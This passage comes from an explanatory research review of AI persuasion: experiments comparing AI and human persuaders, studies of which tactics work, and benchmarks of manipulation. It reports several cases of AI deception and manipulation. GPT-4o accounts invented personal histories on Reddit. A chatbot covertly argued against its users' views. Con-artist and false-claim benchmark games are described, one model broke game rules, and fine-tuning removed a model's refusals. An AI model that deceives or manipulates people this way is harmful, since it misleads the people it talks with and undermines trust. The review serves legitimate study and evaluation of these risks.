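The AI persuaders were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among persuadees who started out opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average.

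For the coaching, debaters returned for two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about half as many factual claims again, but they gained only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Coaching may have done nothing, or it may have helped by a couple of points. (The table compares coached debaters with the AI in their own study and the other groups with an average over three studies. In the debaters' original study, the AI led them by 6.0 points.)

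### Matching human speed and length

The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. This version was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and did not keep its lead over the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

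The test changed speed and length together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Although the two sides tied, the slowed AI wrote more, averaging about 350 words over 6.4 turns per conversation, compared with about 280 words over 4.7 turns for the coached debaters. Per word, the debaters may have been slightly more persuasive. But persuadees could end the conversation after the second turn, and keeping someone talking may itself be part of persuading them.

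Slowing the AI also led persuadees to rate it 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, which may have affected how they responded. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade. Many explained that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed, so they apparently saw little point in arguing with it.

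Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a person or a machine, but a 294-word reply in under a second strongly suggests a machine. Some persuadees may have recognised this and stopped arguing. Slowing the AI would then have weakened that effect as well as reducing the amount of information, and the 4.2 points would reflect both changes. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the replies long and fast and varying only what persuadees are told about their partner.

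### Signatures and donations

Moving a slider takes almost no effort, so researchers also need to measure actions that require more. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation could get people to sign real petitions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took part in this study and in the comparison with experts. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to get their signature without revealing that aim, or with one that discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. The petitions concerned causes such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate site, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked to sign.

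In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, the persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 participants and different instructions for the AI, it raised the share by 19.7 points. Participants in the first experiment also gave about 8 pence more from their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They clicked slightly more often in a dull task that raised money for the organisation, but that result depended on a single petition.

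Effects on support for the petition were only weakly correlated with effects on signing it. The correlation was 0.05 across the fifteen combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. This is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because with only fifteen combinations the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is even wider. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

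A more persuasive result from the same experiments is that attitudes moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A campaign that measures only attitudes would therefore overlook the people it is most likely to move to action. Akbulut and colleagues' finding that India ranked differently for beliefs and for behaviour is another reason to measure both.

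In the comparison with experts, 18 of the canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had collected more than £800,000 over seven years. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same task and was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Each person being persuaded could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

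Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is rough, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly lie between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Linch objects that fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real decisions to donate. The money was also a bonus that people had only just received, and a canvasser who normally asks for regular payments may have skills that don't help to win a single gift of pennies.

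### How long the effects last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their persuadees again. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the policy statements again. For the conversations with these follow-up ratings, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. The people from the donation study received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

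The small remaining effect is evidence that the original shifts were not only politeness towards the researchers, since few people would remember months later what answer the researchers had hoped for. But two measurements can't show when the rest of the effect disappeared, and most of it may have gone within a week. The topic may also matter, since experiments on conspiracy beliefs found effects that lasted two months. Follow-ups after a day, a week and a month would show how the effect declines over time. The first week matters most for a campaign that talks to voters three days before an election.

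### From paid participants to ordinary life

Participants in experiments are paid to spend about a quarter of an hour reading what the persuader writes. Tadepalli argues that this explains most of the results, and that persuasion by AI has had no visible effect on politics. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations had attracted much engagement from real audiences.

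The election result is weak evidence about conversations with AI, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and an advertisement is not a conversation. The texting figures are more informative, and they fit the experiments well. Out of 100,000 voters who received a text, 1,700 would reply. If each moved by ten points, about what the experiments suggest, the average across all 100,000 would move by 0.17 points. No poll could detect a change that small, so the conversations could work as well as they do in studies without visibly changing the result.

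Simon also regards attention as the scarce resource, and expects it to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. This saving is useful to a campaign but not transformative. Cheap conversation can partly make up for the low response rate, since chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports. But each district has a limited number of voters, and most of them will also ignore a second text.

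People who already use a chatbot every day are a different case, because they give it their attention without being asked. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied this case by randomly assigning 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

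If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would put the effect of the hidden arguments between roughly −0.05 and 0.12, so it may be zero and is far below 0.36. But this effect is an average that includes people who never mentioned the economy to their chatbot. The average would be the same if one user in ten raised the subject and each of those moved by 0.34. It is the right figure for judging the danger from a company that secretly alters its chatbot, because the company can't make its users talk about tax. It does not show that hidden arguments fail to persuade the people who hear them, and it is little help in predicting the effect on someone who asks a chatbot outright how to vote.

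At least one experiment suggests that AI can have strong persuasive effects outside paid studies. Researchers from Zurich secretly posted comments written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, reports that the accounts changed minds better than about 98% of real users, and that they invented personal histories, including that of a rape victim. The experiment was widely condemned. It shows that the effect doesn't depend on payment or a researcher's questionnaire, but because people on the forum have already agreed to listen, it doesn't show that AI can hold the attention of people who haven't. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and places current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined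 to include building relationships and holding an audience. Linch also argues that later systems could soon exceed the best humans, and no field result from 2026 can rule this out.

A campaign could settle much of the dispute by running an experiment with its own text messages. Randomizing which voters to contact would be very inefficient, since detecting an average shift of 0.17 points would take more than 260,000 people in each group. It would be more efficient to wait until voters reply, then randomly assign the chatbot to argue for the candidate or discuss a neutral topic. Detecting a three-point effect would take 845 repliers in each group, which would require about 100,000 texts in total at a response rate of 1.7%. Multiplying the effect among repliers by the response rate would then give the average effect on everyone the campaign texted.

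## Finding which features of the talk persuade

Comparing a persuasive conversation with a neutral one measures the combined effect of everything that differs between them. If a campaign's experiment found that conversations with its chatbot moved voters by three points, the campaign still wouldn't know whether the statistics, the friendly tone or the questions about the voter's own life caused the shift. To separate the effects of such features, researchers have compared arguments that succeeded with arguments that failed, labelled persuaders' tactics, and run experiments that randomly assign how the persuader argues.

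### Winning replies on ChangeMyView

The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView is a rare natural record of persuasion. Posters must support their opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning, and when a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta" (Δ) and explain why. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected about 20,600 of the forum's discussions from 2013 to 2015 for *Winning Arguments*.

Comparing all winning replies with all losing ones would mix up the wording with the topic and the stubbornness of the poster. Tan and colleagues therefore worked with matched pairs:

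1. Take an argument that won a delta, meaning everything one challenger wrote in one line of discussion.
2. Among the losing arguments in the same discussion, find the one whose opening reply has the most similar vocabulary. The measure of similarity is the number of words that both replies contain divided by the number that either contains, ignoring very common words such as "the".
3. Have a program guess which of the two won. Random guessing would be right half the time.

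In one pair, the poster argued that drivers should be free to choose their own speed. One challenger asked who would decide what counts as reckless and how courts would assign blame for a crash. The other asked the poster to picture a driver going 35 mph on the same road as one who wants to go 65. The second reply, which was longer, won.

Longer arguments were usually more persuasive. A program that used only word count picked the winner in about 60% of pairs from the opening replies, and in 66% from the full arguments. A program that used the overlap in wording between the opening reply and the original post was right on 65.1% of 807 new pairs. When Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, the overlap program was still right about 64% of the time.

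The best single predictor was low overlap in content words, the words that carry the topic. Winning replies used proportionally fewer of the poster's content words, perhaps because they raised something the poster had not considered. They also shared more of the very common words, mostly function words, which would suggest that accommodation helps to persuade, but this pattern reversed when the replies were cut to equal length, while the pattern for content words held. Cutting a reply also removes part of its argument, so the reversal doesn't prove that matching function words is useless, but it leaves little evidence that matching them helps.

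Winning replies also contained more links and calmer words, even at equal length. A challenger's chances rose with a little back-and-forth and then fell, and none of the 129 challengers who replied six or more times won a delta. Posters who are easy to convince award a delta early and leave, which leaves mostly stubborn posters in the long exchanges, so the decline doesn't show that a challenger should give up after five replies.

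Matching keeps the poster the same but not the challenger. A challenger who supplies links may also know more about the subject, and that knowledge may be what persuades the poster. Tan and colleagues therefore make no causal claims.

### Labelling the persuader's strategies

Counts of words and links miss tactics such as telling a sad story or starting with a small request. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) tests whether labels for such tactics help predict the winners on ChangeMyView. An older dataset has tactic labels from human annotators, and its dialogues end with a decision about money.

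For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 typed conversations in which one crd-worker, randomly assigned to be the persuader, asked another to give part of their pay to Save the Children. Afterwards each person privately entered how much to donate, and 54% of persuadees gave something. Annotators labelled every sentence in 300 of the conversations, using a set of ten persuasion strategies as labels. The last column of the table gives the association between each strategy and donating as a log-odds coefficient. A positive coefficient means that people donated more often when the persuader used the strategy more.

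| Strategy | What the persuader does | Link with donating |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons why a donation would help | 0.06 |
| Emotion appeal | Tries to evoke empathy, anger or guilt | 0.03 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or credentials | −0.11 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request | 0.06 |
| Self-modelling | Promises to donate too | −0.02 |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or of receiving help | 0.36 |
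| Donation information | Explains how the donation works | 0.31 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | 0.11 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks what the persuadee thinks or expects | −0.004 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's life, such as past donations | 0.02 |

Only donation information was statistically significant. Personal stories had a larger coefficient, but persuaders told few of them, so the estimate is very uncertain. Even the significant result could easily be due to chance. If no strategy mattered, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of producing at least one significant result.

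The same caution applies to findings about which tactics suit which people, such as the finding that emotional appeals were associated with more donations from extroverts. Combining ten strategies with five personality traits gives fifty tests, and two or three of those would be significant by chance.

### Tactics that follow success

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the result on donation information. Clear instructions may make it easier to give, or people who already want to give may ask how it works, which prompts the persuader to explain. One of their published conversations shows the second process. The persuadee says donating sounds great and asks whether the money comes out of their reward, and the persuader confirms that it does.

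A feature of the talk can be associated with more donations without causing any of them, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of 100 persuadees are inclined to give. Whatever the persuader says, 80% of the inclined and 20% of the others donate. Persuaders explain the payment only when someone asks, and 60% of the inclined ask, compared with 10% of the others. Then 35 people hear the explanation and 25 of them donate (71%), while 65 people don't hear it and 25 of them donate (38%). The explanation has no effect, but the donation rate is 33 points higher among people who hear it because the inclined are more likely to ask.

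If the researcher had recorded who was inclined to give, the illusion would disappear, because within each group the explanation makes no difference. The general method is to compare like with like and then average:

effect = average over z of [P(donates | tactic, z) − P(donates | no tactic, z)].

Here z stands for what the researcher knows about the persuadee and the conversation. The result is causal only if z includes everything that affects both the persuader's choice of tactic and the persuadee's decision. Every kind of persuadee must also sometimes encounter the tactic and sometimes not. The first condition is very hard to meet in conversation, because persuaders respond from turn to turn to hints of interest or impatience, which a personality survey before the chat can't record. But z should not include what the persuadee says after the tactic. If a sad story makes someone say "how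 awful" and then donate, controlling for that reply removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Randomly assigning the tactic solves this problem. In their second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies. Instructing it to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16 percentage points compared with about 20 for the others. Apart from chance variation, the instruction caused that difference. The facts themselves may not be the cause, because a model that gives more facts may also write more, sound more certain or ask fewer questions.

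### Changing one feature at a time

To learn whether statistics persuade, a researcher would need two messages with the same claim, tone and length, only one of which includes a statistic. *When do Words Matter?* (2018) studies the narrowest case, estimating how changing one word in a sentence affects readers' perceptions. Each result applies only to that word change in that sentence, so showing that a type of word matters in general takes many sentences.

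A researcher who changes one feature of a dialogue can keep everything else the same only until the persuadee answers. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people in Britain talked to a persuasive chatbot under different disclosures. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. Another disclosure made no difference, or one smaller than 3.7 points on a 100-point scale. People who know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them may argue more, which changes the chatbot's replies too. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the disclosure and any changes it caused in the conversation. A regulator deciding whether to require the disclosure needs to know this combined effect, but it doesn't show how the disclosure works.

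The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes between searching texts for features that affect readers and estimating the effect of a feature chosen in advance. A search through thousands of words and topics will find some that correlate with readers' responses by chance, so any feature it finds needs testing on new texts.

Writers and readers may also disagree about what a text contains. If a caller tries to sound polite but a listener hears sarcasm, the listener reacts to the sarcasm. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) therefore models a chain in which the writer intends a property, the reader perceives one, and only the perceived property affects what the reader does. An analyst who labels politeness from the text has to assume that the labels match what readers perceive.

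Unless texts have been edited to differ in only one feature, an analyst estimating that feature's effect must adjust for the rest of the language. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that a poor summary of that remaining language biases the estimate. If angry messages also contain weaker evidence and the summary leaves out evidence, the analyst will wrongly attribute the effect of the weaker evidence to anger. The paper proposes checking fidelity, which is how well the summary represents the remaining language, and overlap, which is whether otherwise similar texts exist with and without the feature.

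One way to measure whether anger persuades is to compare angry and calm texts that are otherwise alike. A language model can summarise each text as an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. But *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) points out that a good enough embedding also encodes whether the text is angry, so no calm text has the same embedding as an angry one and the comparison can't be made. The proposed remedy is to remove from the embedding whatever predicts anger. This makes the comparison possible again, but where anger and weak evidence nearly always occur together, it may also remove information about the weak evidence.

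### Comparing models and their tactics

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) combined random assignment with a search for tactics. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, AI models argued about the US minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, the models raised support on the immigration issue by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.

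The second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Effects varied widely between the two issues and between the sides the models argued for, so the differences between models ranked next to each other are uncertain. Claude's lead over Grok is more certain because it appeared on both issues.

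Each model also received, at random, either a plain instruction to persuade or one that told it to rely on information. The information prompt had been the best of eight in an earlier study by Hackenburg's group. Here it increased the persuasive effect of Claude and Grok but roughly halved that of GPT-5.

To find out why some conditions were more persuasive than others, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini for likely causes. They gave it batches of conversations from a more persuasive and a less persuasive condition, along with the size of each effect. They kept the causes that recurred across batches and merged similar ones, which left ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated all 4,790 conversations on each strategy, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central), and a research assistant rated 100 of them as a check. The human and machine ratings correlated positively on all ten strategies, though agreement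 was lower for hedging and for presenting the discussion as joint problem-solving.

Letting a model propose the strategies can reveal tactics that no existing list includes. But GPT-5 mini knew which side had won, so it was looking for differences that would make a plausible story. The average ratings show how much the information prompt changed at once:

| | GPT-5, plain | GPT-5, information | Claude, plain | Claude, information |
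|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (percentage points) | 20.4 | 11.0 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Sources, evidence and numbers | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Questions about the user | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Rapport and affirmation | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Appeals to morals and values | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Both models cited far more evidence, but GPT-5 also asked many fewer questions and showed less warmth, while Claude changed little in either respect. Perhaps GPT-5 became less persuasive because it stopped engaging with the user. An experiment could test this by telling GPT-5 to keep asking questions while citing evidence.

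Across individual conversations, urging the user to act, for example by calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association with opinion change. Each extra point on the rating went with a shift of 0.38 on a five-point scale. Challenging the user's position went with a shift of 0.33 in the opposite direction, and citing evidence with almost none. The first two associations have the same weakness as the one for donation information in the charity conversations. A chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the user has started to agree, or rebut a user because they keep objecting. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tactics used may depend on how receptive the user is, and that only assigning tactics at random could show their effects.

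### Trust, knowledge and similarity

Other researchers take their categories from theory. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas used the term *communicative action* for talk through which people seek a shared understanding. On this view, a reply can state facts, but it can also, for instance, express trust or point out common ground. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) looked for nine such social dimensions in ChangeMyView replies, using classifiers trained by Choi and colleagues. They then had three older language models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, write replies to the same posts.

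Human replies that won a delta had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than those that didn't, and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity. The models did less of both than the winning humans. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective", which was uncommon in winning human replies.

Crowd-workers compared 100 winning human replies with GPT-3.5-turbo's replies to the same posts. In 83 cases, a majority judged the model's reply more likely to change the poster's view. The models should have done badly if these associations showed how to persuade people. The preference for the model's replies was about as strong when the human reply conveyed knowledge as when it expressed trust, so neither dimension seems to explain it.

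However, the crowd-workers were guessing what would change someone else's mind. Each human reply had changed the poster's view, but no poster saw the model's reply. The result shows only that bystanders judged the model's writing persuasive, and they may have been responding to its polish.

### Finding the moment of persuasion

Labels for whole conversations don't show when a persuadee gave way. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, tried to locate that moment with linear probes. As a language model reads a conversation, it represents the text internally as lists of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists, h, and calculates

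P(persuaded) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Because the model computes h anyway, applying the probe after every turn costs very little.

The researchers trained the probe on roughly 100 persuaded and 100 unpersuaded conversations invented by GPT-4o, using the internal states of Llama 3.2, a small model. They tested it on *Persuasion for Good* and on a collection of conversations between AI agents. In the charity conversations, which average about 20 turns, the probe best separated donors from non-donors around turns 8 to 12, where people typically state their decision. In the AI conversations it best separated the two outcomes only in the last turn or two, because the simulated persuadees stayed sceptical until the end. This difference suggests that simulated dialogues are a poor guide to the timing of human persuasion. GPT-4.1 wrote additional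 unpersuaded conversations to balance the test data, so the probe may have gained some accuracy by recognising machine-written text.

In one conversation, the probe's estimated probability fell sharply when the persuadee said "I choose my own charities independently". It rose again when the persuadee wished the persuader a nice day as they said goodbye, because the probe wrongly scored friendliness as agreement. A similar probe for personality scored a persuadee as less agreeable for asking a clarifying question.

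Even a perfect probe of this kind would find where a decision becomes visible in the words, which may be several turns after the argument that caused it. Stated decisions are also unreliable, since about two in five persuadees who agreed to donate in *Persuasion for Good* later gave nothing. To find the argument that mattered, a researcher could use the probe to choose a promising turn, then run new conversations in which the persuader is randomly assigned to make or omit the argument from that turn.

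### Sounding persuasive and winning the argument

Bystanders' ratings and the outcome of a debate can give quite different rankings. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using a debating platform called PERSUASIO. Thirteen computer science students and nine AI debaters held 192 debates about government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare. The AI debaters were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in a basic version, a version that split the work among several agents, and one that could also look up arguments.

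For perceived persuasiveness, crowd-workers compared pairs of four-turn excerpts and made 9,702 judgements. For what Robinson and colleagues call logical persuasiveness, the platform tracked the claims to which each debater was committed. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. Both rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater i a strength θᵢ such that

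P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

Crowd-workers ranked the nine AI debaters in the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. In the logical ranking, a student came first and five of the top ten were human. The most elaborate versions of GPT-4o and Grok 3 were first and second for perceived persuasiveness but thirteenth and fourteenth in the logical ranking. The student whom the crowd-workers placed last came tenth in the logical ranking.

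Robinson and colleagues conclude that polished language and sound argument are separate abilities. The contrast is weaker than it first appears, because the AI debaters still have an average logical rank of 8, compared with about 14 for the students. Each student also debated only about five times, so one different result could move a student several places.

The second ranking is also a doubtful measure of logic. No independent judge assessed the arguments, and an AI debater lost when it decided that it had conceded or withdrawn its claim. A model trained to be agreeable may concede a point it could have defended, while a stubborn student with a bad argument may hold out for a draw. Robinson and colleagues suggest comparing these results with the verdicts of a neutral adjudicator. If the AI debaters ranked higher under the adjudicator, their losses would reflect a readiness to give in more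 than poor reasoning.

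## Testing language models with simulated listeners

Hackenburg and colleagues needed about eight months of conversations to compare AI models with expert persuaders, and developers release new models faster than that. Some experiments would also be unethical with real people, such as letting a model try to talk someone into joining a terrorist group. Many evaluators therefore use a simulated persuadee, which plays a person with a given opinion, and a judge model. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) report in *It's the Thought that Counts* that a model can complete their 600-topic test in about ten minutes.

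### One test from start to finish

In MakeMePay, a game that OpenAI developed, the model being tested plays a con artist and another model plays the "mark". OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes how the company ran the game on o1, a leading model at the time:

1. The con artist's instructions are to manipulate someone who has just received money into making a payment.
2. The mark's instructions are that it has just received $100 and should be rational about how to use it. GPT-4o always plays the mark.
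3. The two models talk, and the evaluator records any payment.
4. After 1,000 conversations, the evaluator calculates the share that ended in a payment, and the share of the available $100,000 that the marks gave away.

These two scores can rank models differently. After safety training, o1 got a payment in 27% of conversations, up from 24%, but collected only 4% of the money, down from 5%. Its average payment fell from roughly $21 to $15.

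The score also depends on the mark's instructions. The public version of the game, Inspect's *Make Me Pay*, runs on the UK AI Security Institute's testing software and offers three kinds of mark. The "balanced" mark is told to be cautious and rational. The "guarded" mark is told that the other party will try to deceive it and that it must not give money away for any reason. The "generous" mark plays someone who wants to give the money away as soon as possible, so a payment from it provides little evidence of manipulation.

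MakeMeSay tests trickery more than argument. The model being tested receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get its interlocutor to say it. The model wins only if the interlocutor says the word first and cannot identify it when asked afterwards. Inspect's *MakeMeSay* reports a trial in which GPT-4o won 35% of 20 games, compared with the 30% that OpenAI had reported. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 59%. GPT-4o also broke the rules in 20% of the games by saying the codeword first, so a low score can result from rule-breaking as well as from failure to trick the interlocutor.

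### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

If such games all measured one ability, they should rank models in a similar order. The most thorough check so far, by Dementaviciute and colleagues, found an average rank correlation of only 0.25 among nine tests adapted from published studies. The fifteen models ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini played every persuadee, and GPT-4o was the judge wherever a test needed one. In three of the original tests, each model had played its own persuadee, which mixes up how persuasive a model is with how easily it gives in.

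| Test | Type | The model's task | What the score measures | Rank correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Rational | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | Change in the persuadee's stated support | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Rational | Justify choosing one argument over another | How often a judge model prefers the text to one by GPT-4 | 0.65 |
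| Reduce Meat | Rational | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intention | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Rational | Make a human's text more persuasive | Rating by a program trained on human comparisons | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Rational | Win a reluctant persuadee's agreement to a harmless request | Judge model's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Manipulative | Get the persuadee to say a codeword | Share of games won | 0.58 |
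| MakeMePay | Manipulative | Con the persuadee out of money | Average dollars paid | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Manipulative | Convince the persuadee of a false fact | Share of answers that repeat the falsehood | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Manipulative | Defend a wrong answer in a debate between three agents | Shift of the other two towards it | Not calculated |

Of the seven models that came first on at least one test, Claude Fable 5.1 did so on two and came last on another.

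Random variation in the scores could produce this kind of disagreement, so Dementaviciute and colleagues split each test's items into random halves and compared the scores from the two halves. Reliability, which is 1 for a perfectly repeatable test, was between 0.82 and 0.99 for eight of the tests. They left Mislead Debate out of the main analysis because its reliability was only 0.74, apparently due in large part to their cap on the length of its messages.

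They then estimated how well the tests would agree without any noise, using a standard correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B).

If two tests correlate at 0.25 and each has a reliability of 0.9, correcting for noise raises the correlation to 0.28. If each had a reliability of 0.3, the corrected correlation would be 0.83, and noise would explain most of the disagreement. For the eight reliable tests, the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29. Changing the judge model or the persuadee affected the rankings much less than changing the test did. In every test the researchers reran this way, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.73 or more.

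When the researchers allowed for the added uncertainty from the choice of models, their interval for the average correlation ran from 0.00 to 0.50. Much of the agreement came from the smallest models, which most tests ranked near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was 0.00. This is a small sample, but regulators care most about these models, and their developers commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

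The five tests of rational persuasion correlated fairly well with one another, at 0.56 on average. The three reliable tests of manipulation correlated at only 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rational tests. This split is suggestive at best, since there are only eight tests and the 0.03 is an average of three pairs. The researchers also tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and after correction for this, a split this clear would occur by chance about 39% of the time. The classification is debatable too, because Benign Request counts as rational although its instructions list fifteen manipulative strategies the model may use.

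Even the agreement between the rational tests may have little to do with persuasion. Models that do well on general tests of knowledge and following instructions also tend to do well on most of the rational tests. When the researchers removed the part of each ranking that general capability predicts, the correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to about zero.

### Ability, willingness and refusals

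In all nine tests the model is told to persuade, and some models decline, which makes three quantities easy to confuse. *Ability* is how often a model succeeds when it tries to persuade, *willingness* is how often it tries when asked, and *tendency* is how often it tries without being asked.

The False Claim test shows how the first two combine. A model has to write 1,320 paragraphs, each presenting misleading evidence for a false answer to a factual question. The persuadee reads each paragraph and answers the question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood instead of supporting it. The fifteen models declined in one of these two ways in 12% to 84% of their paragraphs, and those that declined more scored lower.

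When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the false answer, the persuadee accepted it 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its score therefore depends on how the evaluator scores the paragraphs in which it did not. The table compares it with a hypothetical model that declines only 12% of the time and has the median success rate. The third row is the product of the first two, which assumes that a paragraph in which the model declines the task never convinces anyone.

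| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness: paragraphs that support the falsehood | 36% | 88% |
| Ability: success rate of those paragraphs | 91% | 63% |
| Score if declining counts as zero | 33% | 55% |
| Score if the evaluator leaves those paragraphs out | 91% | 63% |

Counting a refusal as zero shows what people will get if they ask the released model to deceive someone. Leaving refusals out better estimates how persuasive the model would be if someone removed its safeguards, which is possible. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and its refusal rates on five kinds of extremely harmful topic fell from between 9% and 39% to at most 2%.

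Leaving refusals out could inflate a model's success rate, because the model may decline to argue for the most implausible falsehoods and argue only for the easier ones. Comparing models only on items that all of them attempted would help, but sometimes there are no such items. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, so it comes last if refusals count as failures and has no score if they are left out. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a model before its final safety training, as OpenAI did with o1.

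Refusals explain part of the disagreement between the tests. Excluding outright refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34. Scoring only the False Claim paragraphs that supported the falsehood raised that test's average correlation with the others from −0.26 to 0.38. A low manipulation score may therefore reflect strong safeguards, so it is poor evidence that a model is unable to manipulate people.

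### Attempts on harmful topics

Kowal and colleagues measured only whether models try to persuade, not whether they succeed. They instructed each model to convince a simulated listener that started out disbelieving a statement. A judge model then labeled whether each message attempted to persuade, and another model checked for refusals. The statements ranged from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and encouragement to commit violence.

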